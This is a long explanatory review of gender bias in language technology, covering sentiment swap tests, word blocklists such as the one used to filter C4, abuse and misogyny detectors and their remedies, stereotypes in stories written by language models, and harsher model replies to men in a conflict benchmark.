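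The earthquake study used the same tools on templates and on real posts, which allows a rough comparison. Azure's average on the bias index was 0.29 for the templates and 0.18 for the posts, and SentimentR's was 0.21 and 0.04. One gendered word has less influence in a longer text. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad warn that a longer text can contain several gendered words, whose effects may add up. In Levshina and colleagues' swap check on real sentences, most labels stayed the same, which also suggests that the rest of the text usually matters more.

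A bigger limitation is that the corpus includes "wife", "aunt" and "girlfriend", but not "spinster", "mistress" or "widow". A system could pass the test and still score every text about spinsters as negative. The corpus has also been public since 2018, so newer language models may have been trained on its sentences.

Short templates also leave out the descriptions that distinguish real texts about women from those about men. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) used a swap to separate the effect of such descriptions from that of gendered words in stories written by language models. A sentiment classifier had found more positive sentences for female characters. The researchers swapped the names, pronouns and gendered nouns, then ran the classifier again. Most of the gap still favored the characters who had originally been female, so it came mainly from what the stories said about them.

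Another check is to use two very different classifiers. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) scored the answers of 22 language models with both RoBERTa and VADER, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.785. This makes it less likely that the ranking is due to a quirk of one tool, but it would not reveal a bias that both tools share.

A good swap test also needs a comparison that keeps gender the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, included a version that changed only the patient's name, for example from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah". If changing the name alters the answer as often as changing the gender does, the model is unstable rather than biased. Sentiment tests need the same control, because Azure's scores varied widely even among different female relatives.

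### When equal scores are the wrong target

Sentiment software should clearly give "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" the same score, because both sentences state the same emotion and gender doesn't change it. Other swaps change the facts. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 cases out of its comparisons because they involved pregnancy or organs such as the ovaries and prostate, and changing the patient's gender would have made no medical sense.

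Pairs of gendered words whose meanings have diverged are harder to test this way. "She was his mistress" and "He was her master" describe different relationships, so a program that gave them the same score would score at least one incorrectly. "Spinster" and "bachelor" both describe an unmarried person but convey different attitudes. Whether their scores should match depends on what the scores are for. Similarly, Mohammad would keep prejudiced lexicon entries for research on prejudice but not for other tasks.

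The averaging method of Yeganegi and colleagues avoids this choice but can hide the problem. If a gendered word has several counterparts, the method uses the one with the closest sentiment. For "spinster", it might use an unflattering term for an unmarried man instead of the ordinary word "bachelor". The two scores would then be similar, and the test would miss the difference that Schulz described.

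Women and men may express emotions differently, so Herbert and colleagues accept that a gender difference in a model's predictions could sometimes be justified. They have no data to settle this, and use equal results as a practical baseline. Human labels can also be biased. Herbert and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which people watched the same baby react and tended to call the reaction anger if they believed the baby was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl. A model that reproduced those labels exactly would score well for accuracy but fail a swap test, and the swap test would be the better guide in that case.

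## Offensive-word lists and abuse detectors

Sentiment software scores texts, but some programs delete or block a text because of a single word. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found that one widely used list of banned words removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men (4.2% and 2.3%). Detectors that learn from examples can make similar mistakes, and one classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. Researchers have reduced these false alarms, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

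### How a list of banned words works

A blocklist is a sentiment lexicon with only one label, "bad". The usual rule removes a text if it contains at least one listed word, however harmless the rest is. In VADER, a positive word can offset a negative one, but nothing can offset a word on a blocklist. If "vagina" is listed, a medical guide that uses the word once is removed, just like a pornographic page that uses it in every line.

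Long texts are at greater risk. If each word has a probability p of being on the list, and the words are independent, a text of n words is removed with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering removal (an invented figure), a 400-word page has a 4% chance of being removed and a 4,000-word article has a 33% chance.

The best-known example is the list that Google used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text on which it trained its T5 language model. The picture library Shutterstock wrote the list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, to keep unwanted words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The company calls the choice of words subjective and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, where a mistake removes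 one suggestion, but in a training corpus the same mistake deletes a whole page.

### Women's and men's bodies on the list

An early copy of the list, *swearWords.json*, has about 340 entries. The version that filtered C4 may differ in places, but the early copy is enough for a rough count:

| Entries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Plain medical terms for genitals | vagina, vulva, clitoris | penis |
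| All names for breasts or genitals, including slang and phrases | 26 | 11 |
| Entries with "girl" or "boy", alone or inside a longer word such as "cowgirl" | 12 | 1 ("playboy") |

The totals depend on what counts as a body part. Including the six words for semen, for example, raises the men's total to 17. "Testicle" and "scrotum" are not on the list, though slang for both is. "Breast" appears only in the phrase "big breasts", so an article about breast cancer could pass the filter if it didn't use the word "nipple", which is also on the list.

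"Woman", "wife" and "lesbian" are not on the list either. It does include the phrase "girl on", but not "boy on". A filter that matches phrases exactly would delete a page containing "the girl on the bicycle".

Later lists can inherit these choices or make them more unequal. The software package *sensitive_words*, which shares most of its entries with the Shutterstock list, includes "vagina", "vulva" and "clitoris" but not "penis". *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor with more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, merges many existing lists, so a doubtful entry in any of them can carry over.

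### What the filter removed from C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, about 8%, but removed 21% of the text. The deleted pages were therefore, on average, about three times as long as the remaining ones, as one would expect if long pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

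The researchers used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The list includes "rape" and "rapist", which could explain the loss of some legal pages.

They also measured which words for groups of people were most likely to be removed, using PMI, the measure of association that Schnell and Xu used. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more likely to be removed than words for race or ethnicity. They then read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned these two words. Of the pages with "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, compared with 36% of those with "gay".

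So most of the deleted pages that mentioned lesbians were of the kind the filter was meant to remove. This fits the earlier finding that "lesbian" falls among the sexual words in embeddings trained on unfiltered web text. The filter probably weakens that association, but it also deletes some ordinary pages that could have balanced it, such as pages about same-sex marriage.

### Mentions of women and men under seven filters

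Stranisci and Hardmeier compared women and men directly. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages from a 2024 Common Crawl release and identified the people named in them by matching names to Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database. They applied seven filters and counted the mentions of these people each removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western ones.

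| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate terms | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Hate-speech classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
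| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter based on popular web pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The two lists and three classifiers nearly always removed women more often than men, although Perspective showed almost no difference. The trained classifiers were not consistently fairer than the lists, since profanity-check removed Western women about four times as often as Western men.

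The effect on the whole corpus is smaller than these ratios suggest. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by a calculation from the published figures, 21.2% after filtering with Shutterstock's list. The quality filters, which remove pages that differ too much from a chosen model, had a larger effect in the other direction, and the one based on popular web pages would raise women's share to about 25%. These samples contain little text about women mainly because men account for nearly four-fifths of the mentions before any filtering.

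Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check how many of the removed sentences were harmful. If sentences naming women are more often pornographic or abusive, a perfect filter would also remove more of them. The test covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so it gives little evidence about words like "wife" or "spinster", or about patients in a medical article. It also applied the two lists to individual sentences, whereas the C4 rule would remove more text because it deletes whole pages.

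The test is hard to repeat for the newest language models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now rarely publish their filters. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering harmful text.

### HurtLex and its 17 kinds of insult

HurtLex is a list of hurtful words that keeps different kinds of insult apart. Bassignana, Basile and Patti, in *Hurtlex*, started from more than 1,000 Italian words that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had collected for a parliamentary committee on hate. The 17 categories include ethnic slurs, animals, disabilities, crime and homosexuality. No category is reserved for insults to women, but two are closely related to them:

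- words for female genitals, 2.78% of the entries
- words related to prostitution, 5.01%

Words for male genitals make up 7.07% of the list, more than twice the share of words for female genitals, which reverses the pattern in Shutterstock's list. One possible reason is that De Mauro collected insults, and a word for male genitals can insult anyone, much as English speakers call a foolish man a "dick". Shutterstock listed words to avoid showing sexual pictures.

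Bassignana and colleagues checked each sense of the words by hand, then translated them using a multilingual dictionary database. "Finocchio", for example, is the name of a Rome metro station, the Italian word for fennel, and a slur for a gay man. Discarding the station sense prevented a useless translation. They released one version in 53 languages with only the offensive senses, and a broader one that adds words with negative connotations or insulting figurative uses.

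The boundary between the versions is uncertain. In a first trial with three labels, two experts agreed on 87.6% of the senses. When the researchers divided the middle label in two, two other experts agreed on only 61%. Separating senses also doesn't help a program that looks up only the word and its part of speech, as Bassignana and colleagues did when they tested the list on tweets. Such a program would flag the word for fennel as a slur even in a recipe.

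HurtLex can still help find real abuse. In a 2018 competition to detect misogyny in tweets, a team that used its categories came first in both English and Spanish. The most useful categories included prostitution, female genitals and male genitals. But the team's trained classifier combined the categories with other evidence, so a single word did not have to decide the result. A category's usefulness also depends on the target. In about 6,000 Italian tweets about immigrants and ethnic minorities, words for female genitals did not appear.

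### Detectors that learn to distrust "woman"

Even without a list of banned words, a trained abuse detector can treat the word "woman" as a sign of abuse if most of its training examples containing that word are abusive.

The way researchers collect examples encourages this. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so they search for words likely to appear in it. For the Danish collection in *Annotating Online Misogyny*, Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski searched for slurs but also for broad terms such as "sex" and "women". They used several platforms and search methods to limit the bias from these searches.

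Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured gender bias in detectors trained on two sets of tweets. One set had about 18,000 tweets collected with search terms such as "feminazi", and a third of them were sexist. The other had about 60,000 tweets, of which 18.5% were abusive or hateful. The researchers tested the detectors on 576 pairs of short sentences that differed only in gender, some harmless and some abusive.

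They compared the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that a detector flags, for each sex with the overall rate:

gap = |FPR − FPR(women)| + |FPR − FPR(men)|

The test has equal numbers of sentences about women and men, so the overall rate is halfway between the women's and men's rates, and the gap is the difference between those two rates. If a detector flags 40% of the harmless sentences about women and 15% of those about men (invented figures), the overall rate is 27.5% and the gap is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 percentage points.

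The nine detectors trained on the sexist tweets had gaps of 14 to 37 points, and the bias was always towards words for women. With the larger dataset, the gap was never more than 4.5 points. Park and colleagues attributed the improvement to that dataset's size, balance and more systematic collection. This suggests that false alarms about women come largely from the training examples and are not an unavoidable part of detecting abuse.

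### Three remedies and their cost

Park and colleagues tried three remedies on the detectors trained on the sexist tweets. They used word embeddings from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes, added copies of the training tweets with the gendered words swapped, and first trained the detectors on the larger set of tweets.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random abusive text a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. These are the results for one of the three types of neural network they tested:

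| Remedy | AUC, real tweets | AUC, test sentences | Gap in false alarms | Gap in missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 25.4 points | 30.1 points |
| Altered embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| Swapped copies | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Altered embeddings and swapped copies | 0.873 | 0.667 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Larger set first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 5.9 | 8.1 |

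Altered embeddings did little on their own. Combined with swapped copies, they nearly closed both gaps and lowered accuracy on real tweets by only about 1.5%. The resulting detector made mistakes about women and men equally often, but it was still poor at telling abusive test sentences from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.667. Using all three remedies gave much better results on the test sentences but lowered accuracy on real tweets further.

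The drop in score on real tweets may also overstate the harm. Park and colleagues point out that the test tweets have the same bias as the training tweets. If "woman" predicts the label in that collection, a detector that stops relying on the word will score lower there, even if it would work better elsewhere.

Gender swapping is less suitable for misogyny detection, because misogyny is by definition hatred of women. A misogynous tweet rewritten to be about men is still abusive but no longer misogynous, so its original label is wrong.

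### Adding harmless sentences about women

In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) avoided this problem by adding harmless tweets about women. They had trained their detector on 4,000 tweets, 45% of them misogynous. To test it, they looked up synonyms of "woman" in a thesaurus, kept those that occurred at least three times in the tweets, and put them into 1,464 short sentences, half harmless and half misogynous.

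Researchers found the words that appeared too often in misogynous tweets and added harmless tweets containing them, until the share of tweets with those words that were misogynous matched the share in the whole training set. One version also matched the lengths of the tweets. As a control, they added the same number of randomly chosen tweets.

| Training set | AUC, real tweets | Unevenness of false alarms | Unevenness of missed misogyny |
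|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.717 | 17.49 | 20.64 |
| Targeted tweets added | 0.705 | 9.61 | 18.65 |
| Targeted tweets added, lengths matched | 0.700 | 8.80 | 12.42 |
| Random tweets added | 0.713 | 11.44 | 26.28 |
| Random tweets added, lengths matched | 0.714 | 12.18 | 26.90 |

The unevenness figures show how much the error rates vary between words, so lower is better. Adding random tweets produced well over half of the improvement in false alarms, so much of it came from having more data. But the random tweets made the misses more uneven, while the targeted tweets made them less uneven.

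The remedy reduced false alarms for every word, but it also made the detectors miss more of the misogynous test sentences, which is a more serious problem than the small drop in AUC. Nozza and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had added only harmless examples. Adding some misogynous tweets that do not contain the usual words might reduce the problem, though they did not try it.

All the test words refer to women, so the study shows that the detector treated some of those words worse than others, not that it treated women worse than men. The labels are also debatable. The test labels the statement that women "should be protected" harmless, although it could express benevolent sexism.

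### Danish posts without insults

Zeinert and colleagues had their Danish posts labelled by people of different ages and backgrounds, who discussed difficult cases every week. Of roughly 2,000 misogynistic posts, about 1,300 expressed neosexism, the belief that women have already achieved equality and that complaints of discrimination are unjustified. Benevolent sexism, a separate category, was much rarer.

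Neosexist posts can contain no offensive words. One asked for research showing that childbirth is why mothers miss out on promotions. A blocklist would not flag it, and some readers would consider it a fair question. Lists therefore miss the most common form of misogyny in this collection, but a detector trained to find it could also flag ordinary political disagreement.

The master's thesis *Towards Gender-Inclusivity in Danish NLP* examined gender bias in Danish toxicity classifiers and in three ready-made sentiment models. Its analysis covered people who are neither women nor men, and it tried two remedies that add examples to the toxicity classifiers' training data.

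### Women's health terms

Blocking offensive words can unintentionally remove health information. A rule like C4's deletes a page about cervical screening if it mentions the vagina, and a page about breastfeeding if it mentions a nipple. Men's health is affected too, because the early list includes "penis", "semen" and "rectum", but the list has three plain medical terms for women's genitals and one for men's. Dodge and colleagues confirmed that C4's filter deleted medical pages, though they did not report how many concerned women.

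They argue that models trained without text about a group will work less well for that group. Removing text about gynaecology could likewise make models worse at answering questions about it, but testing this would require training one model on each version of C4 and asking both the same medical questions.

Phone keyboards have had a similar problem. Truthdig's *Google's Strange Discomfort With Sexuality* reports that the dictionary in Android's KitKat version lacked about 1,400 English words, including "uterus", "Tampax" and "condoms". It also lacked "LSAT", an American law school entrance test, so prudishness can't explain every omission. Unlike C4's filter, the keyboard did not delete anything, but its dictionary left out a basic word for women's anatomy.

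### Whether to shorten the lists

The main argument for blocklists is that the abuse is real. Zeinert and colleagues cite an Amnesty International survey in eight countries, in which 23% of women had experienced online abuse or harassment. Of these, 41% had felt at least once that their physical safety was threatened. Human moderators can develop serious psychological problems from reading abuse all day, so some automatic filtering protects them as well.

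Filtered text still contains plenty of harmful material. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl after filtering. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports that the *Washington Post* found pornography in C4, as well as more than 72,000 uses of "swastika", a word on the blocklist. These findings show that the existing list deletes medical pages without reliably keeping out the material it was meant to block, though they could also be taken as a reason for longer lists.

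Filtering training text can also make abuse harder to detect later. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite research by Longpre and colleagues in which models trained on text without toxic content were worse at recognising toxicity. A model may therefore need to see some abuse of women during training to identify it.

Dodge and colleagues recommend not using blocklists to filter web corpora. That is reasonable if a single listed word is enough to delete a page, but it doesn't follow that every entry is equally harmful. Removing "vagina" from the list would probably let in few pornographic pages, since most of them must contain other listed words. Removing common slurs could let in much more abuse.

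Researchers could check this with the two versions of C4 that Dodge and colleagues published. For each word on the list, they could count the pages that the filter deleted because of that word alone, then read a sample of them. If most of the pages deleted only for "vulva" were medical, that word should be removed from the list.

Moderators can use a word list to flag posts for human review instead of deleting them. IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators, still links to Shutterstock's list and mentions this use, but advises caution with word filters in any language. On a large platform, moderators could not read every post that contains a listed word. Limiting review to insults and leaving out plain medical terms would reduce their work while still catching much of the explicit abuse.

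## What language models write about women

Language models can word text differently for women and men even when the request gives no reason for it. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (Stańczak et al., 2021) examined the words that models produced next to the names of about 250,000 politicians. These words were more negative for men in English but for women in most of the other six languages. In tests from 2026, newer models used more words for warmth in stories for girls and more words for ability in stories for boys. They also replied more harshly to men than to women who described the same misconduct.

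### Politicians in seven languages

Stańczak and colleagues gave each model a politician's name with a blank in front of it and collected the adjectives and verbs the model ranked most likely to fill the blank. They did not put the name in a sentence because even a simple one can influence which words the model predicts. Spanish, for example, has two verbs for "to be", and one of them suggests a temporary state. The researchers then compared the words for women and men using PMI and the hidden-variable model that Hoyle and colleagues had built for books.

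In English, words about looks ("blonde", "lovely") and marital status ("divorced", "unmarried") were more typical of women. Words more typical of men included "bold" and "independent", but also "fascist" and "bolshevik". The researchers think a few strongly positive words for women, such as "beloved", explain why the English results favoured women. Another possible reason is that most notorious dictators were men, in which case some of the negative words are accurate.

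In Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, the words for women were less favourable. Russian words for women were more often positive and more often negative, and Chinese showed no clear pattern. In French, one comparison favoured men and another favoured women. Each language required a different sentiment lexicon, so some of the differences between languages may come from the lexicons.

### Hurtful completions and regard

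Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, counted insults. They combined 15 unfinished sentences, such as "The woman dreams of being a ___", with 28 words for people, half of them female. This gave 420 sentences in each of six languages. They had versions of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, complete the sentences, and looked up the results in HurtLex, the list that sorts hurtful words into 17 categories. The score is a simple share, where K is the number of completions per sentence:

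HONEST = hurtful completions / (number of sentences × K)

With K = 20, each model produces 8,400 completions. An English model, BERT-large, scored 4.3%, which is about 360 hurtful completions. The averages for all the models show a clear difference in the kind of insult:

| HurtLex category | Sentences about women | Sentences about men |
|---|---|---|
| Prostitution | 9% | 1.4% |
| Female genitals | 9% | 3% |
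| Homosexuality | 1.2% | 4% |
| General derogatory words | 9.2% | 12.3% |

Sexual insults were mostly about women, and general insults were more often about men. The second difference is less certain because HurtLex lists some Italian insults, such as "cretino" (moron), only in the masculine, so the count misses some insults to women. Results also vary by language. *Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (2023) applied the same test and found fewer hurtful completions for women than for men in Czech and Slovak, but more in Polish.

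A sentence can harm a person's image without containing an insult. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng et al., 2019) therefore proposes a measure called regard, or how favourably a text presents a person or group. Its example is "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", where XYZ stands for any person. The sentiment is positive because the friend is happy, but the regard for XYZ is low because people look down on pimps. A sentence about a kind man who died alone has negative sentiment but high regard for the man.

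People labelled about 300 sentences for both sentiment and regard. The labels correlated more closely for sentences about someone's reputation (0.95) than for sentences about jobs (0.70), since a writer can name a despised job in neutral words. When GPT-2 continued the sentences, regard was more often negative for men in those about reputation and for women in those about jobs, where "prostitute" was a frequent continuation. The model could therefore look biased against either sex, depending on how the sentence began.

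These figures describe models that only continued or completed text. Companies train current chatbots to follow requests and avoid insults, so the 9% from HONEST is not a reasonable estimate for these chatbots.

### Work documents in English and Hindi

For *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, researchers had six models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1, write 23,400 short texts in the role of a worker in India. A teacher might write a lesson plan, for example. The researchers varied the worker's gender, occupation and personality, then compared the embedding of each sentence, s, with the average embeddings of stereotypically male sentences (containing words such as "ambitious") and stereotypically female ones ("nurturing"):

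score(s) = cos(s, male average) − cos(s, female average)

The whole text gets the score of its most extreme sentence. If three sentences score 0.02, −0.01 and 0.09 (invented figures), the text scores 0.09, even though most of it is close to neutral.

Without instructions about personality, all six models leaned towards the male stereotype in both languages, and five leaned further in Hindi. Part of this probably comes from the task, because the male word list includes "engineer" and "decisive", which suit a work document whoever writes it. The differences between workers are better evidence. Compared with texts by a worker of unstated gender, texts by women were closer to the female stereotype and texts by men were closer to the male one.

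Personality sometimes had a larger effect than gender. Manipulative and callous characters sounded more stereotypically male, but so did characters defined by agreeableness or honesty. Three people compared 100 pairs of texts and usually found the version with a personality more stereotyped (66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi ones). This supports the finding about personality, but they didn't compare women with men. The score measures only closeness to a stereotype, so a text that portrays a woman as admirable could get the same score as one that portrays her as incompetent.

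### Plans for men and feelings for women

McKenna and Tshuma (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Their article, *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, concludes that the chatbots gave men plans and futures, and women emotions and relationships. It mentions 112 story prompts, but their paper, *Insidious by Design* (2026), shows that only 96 of these asked for stories and the other 16 asked about economic development. Each story prompt began with one of twelve names and a simple event, such as getting out of bed or collecting a school-leaving certificate.

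In one ChatGPT story, Jacobus imagines running his own company in ten years. In a Grok story, Jean has three distinctions in her exams, but the story turns at once to her mother's embrace. Parents followed a similar pattern. Fathers were often stoic and smelled of engine oil, while mothers cried, hugged people and explained the moral of the story.

The researchers call the study exploratory and did not count how often each pattern occurred. The choice of names also mixes gender with race. All three Afrikaans names belong to men, so when Schalk gets an engineering bursary and Nompilo thinks about a former lover, either gender or race could explain the contrast. The stories about Black men also focused more on hardship than those about white men. Adding an Afrikaans woman's name would help separate the two effects.

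An accidental comparison shows how much context affects what ChatGPT writes. The researchers had included their own names, and ChatGPT made "Sioux McKenna" a character in a New York apartment, preoccupied with a mysterious man. When McKenna tried again from her own account, the character was a South African education researcher thinking about a seminar.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

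*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that the chatbot comparison lacks. The researchers analysed 62,873 short bedtime stories that 16 models wrote from prompts differing only in the storyteller, the family's country of origin and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They counted words from existing dictionaries, including words for agency (independence and drive) and communion (care and connection).

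| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, for daughters | Per 1,000 words, for sons | Difference for sons, adjusted for model, country and storyteller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

To combine the first two rows, the researchers took the logarithm of each adjusted ratio and subtracted one from the other:

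log(agency ratio) − log(communion ratio) = 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151

The ratio of agency to communion words was about 16% higher in stories for sons (e^0.151 ≈ 1.16). It was higher for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the result for Mistral 7B could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, about 49% (0.402 on the log scale). Agency words were more frequent in stories for sons, and communion words in stories for daughters, with every storyteller and every country.

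At these rates, a 150-word story for a son has about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than one for a daughter. No parent would notice the difference in a single story, and a child would have to hear many such stories before it added up to much.

The counts also include every word in a story, whichever character it describes, and the prompts set the gender of the listener, not the hero. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories to check whether the counts matched readers' impressions. The match was fairly good for communion (a correlation of 0.67), weak for agency (0.25) and almost absent for ability (0.04). The finding that daughters get warmer stories is therefore more convincing than the finding that sons get stories with more capable heroes.

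Not every difference favoured sons. Words for immoral conduct were 19% more frequent in their stories, which could mean more villains or more misbehaving boys.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They could tell from its internal numbers whether the prompt mentioned a daughter or a son. But replacing the numbers for one with those for the other affected the agency and communion words no more than random changes did, so the experiment did not find where information about the child's gender affects the story.

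### Missing women, appearance and sexual content

Six leading models included hardly any female characters when University of Washington researchers asked them for children's stories about animals, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Children's Stories Have a 'Neutrality' Problem* (2026) reports that 2% of characters were female and that the models used gender-neutral terms 57% of the time. If both figures have the same base, about 41% of the characters were male. Comparing how positively a model describes female and male characters would not reveal this problem, because it includes only the characters who appear.

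The evidence on appearance is older or less precise. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a paper on gender in AI-written animal stories, cites research by Lucy and Bamman in which GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their looks and linked male characters with power. It also cites Spillner's study of ChatGPT stories, which overrepresented women in stereotypically female jobs but also in some stereotypically male ones, perhaps because developers had tried to correct the stereotype. *We No Longer Recognized Her as a Human Being* (Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes, 2025) found gendered differences in how 52 AI-written character descriptions presented the bodies of people with dementia, but the sample is too small to establish a general rate.

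Bedtime stories and lesson plans are also unlikely to contain sexual content. A better test would be to ask current chatbots for adult fiction about women and men in the same roles, then count references to looks, feelings and sex separately. Separate counts matter because a love story can mention a character's body without demeaning her.

### Harsher replies to men

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general bias towards men. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 conflicts in which the user admits to treating someone badly and asks for an opinion. In one, the user spent money meant for feeding bees in winter and told the partner who helps run the apiary to trust the decision. Language models drafted the cases without mentioning gender, and other models checked them. The researchers then made two versions of each case, one beginning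 "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man".

They gave both versions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another language model then measured the tone of each reply. These are the averages across the ten models, calculated from the published results:

| What the reply contained | Partner conflicts: men at fault | Partner conflicts: women at fault | Public conflicts: men at fault | Public conflicts: women at fault |
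|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning words | 9.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Understanding words | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Share that showed empathy for the user | 12% | 21% | 17% | 21% |
| Share that corrected or lectured the user | 68% | 53% | 47% | 39% |
| Full blame on the user | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |

In partner conflicts, all ten models were harsher to men on all six measures. The gaps were smaller in public conflicts, such as disputes at work, and the severity ratings there were nearly equal.

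The result does not depend on the bias of one measuring model. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the measuring model, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the user's gender, and the majority's choice agreed with the measuring model 76% to 83% of the time.

The researchers also tested several versions of Qwen3. The larger versions had wider gaps in condemning and lecturing language, and extra reasoning before the reply did not reliably narrow them. Training the model to follow instructions often made the replies harsher to men while keeping the gentler tone towards women. This suggests that the gap may not come only from the text a model first learns from.

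### Favour, protectiveness or both

In the partner conflicts, the victim's gender changes along with the user's. A man describes mistreating his girlfriend, and a woman describes mistreating her boyfriend. Harsher replies to men could therefore reflect leniency towards female wrongdoers, concern for female victims, or both. Concern for a female victim is a less likely explanation in the public conflicts, where the other person has no stated gender. The gender gap in full blame was about 6 percentage points in the public conflicts, compared with 23 in the partner conflicts.

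The 6-point gap suggests that the models are somewhat more lenient towards women even when no woman needs protecting. Protectiveness could account for much of the remaining 17 points, but subtracting one gap from the other doesn't prove it, because quarrels between partners differ from disputes at work in other ways too. Bad behaviour between partners is easier to explain by insecurity or poor communication, and the models may apply that explanation more readily to women.

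The results only partly support the argument that the models' firmer warnings to men could be defended because men's violence tends to cause more serious injuries. Among the five kinds of partner conflict, the gaps in condemning words and severity were widest for mild violence. But the gap in full blame was narrowest for mild violence (19 points) and widest for invasion of privacy (26 points), where physical strength is hardly relevant.

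Leniency benefits the woman who asks, but it can resemble benevolent sexism if the reply treats her as too fragile to be responsible for her actions. It can also harm men, because many of the prompts ask what the partner should do, and a reply that plays down a woman's misconduct may give her boyfriend weaker advice about protecting himself.

Adding same-sex couples to the partner conflicts would help separate the explanations. If a woman and a man each mistreat a girlfriend, the victim's gender is the same, so a gap in the replies would point to leniency towards women. If a man mistreats a girlfriend in one version and a boyfriend in the other, a gap would point to protectiveness towards women. Stereotypes about gay and lesbian couples could affect the replies too, so the test would also need versions that don't state the partner's gender.

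## Rewriting training text and altering word embeddings

Language models learn their associations from text, so researchers have tried rewriting the text before training. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, replaced gendered nouns such as "showgirl" with neutral ones and gave three small models further training on the result. All the retrained versions did better on one test of stereotyping, but most did worse on another. A 2025 experiment suggests that much of the gain in such studies comes from the extra training, regardless of the text's gender content. Other researchers have changed word embeddings directly. This can give matched pairs equal scores, but it leaves most of the gender information recoverable.

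### How Bartl and Leavy collected 692 terms

Bartl and Leavy looked for English nouns that mark gender with a beginning or an ending, such as "man-cave", "spokeswoman" and "showgirl". They searched a sample of web text containing 200 million words and punctuation marks, then narrowed down the results in three rounds:

1. **First reading.** They removed misspellings, surnames and accidental matches such as "ramen", which left 663 words.
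2. **Dictionary check.** They looked up each word in BabelNet, a database that combines WordNet, Wikipedia and other sources, and dropped the words without an entry. This left 417.
3. **Second reading.** They removed words unrelated to gender, such as "boycott", and added missing male forms such as "nobleman". About 350 words remained.

They then chose one neutral variant for each word. Adding the plurals brought the catalogue to 692 pairs.

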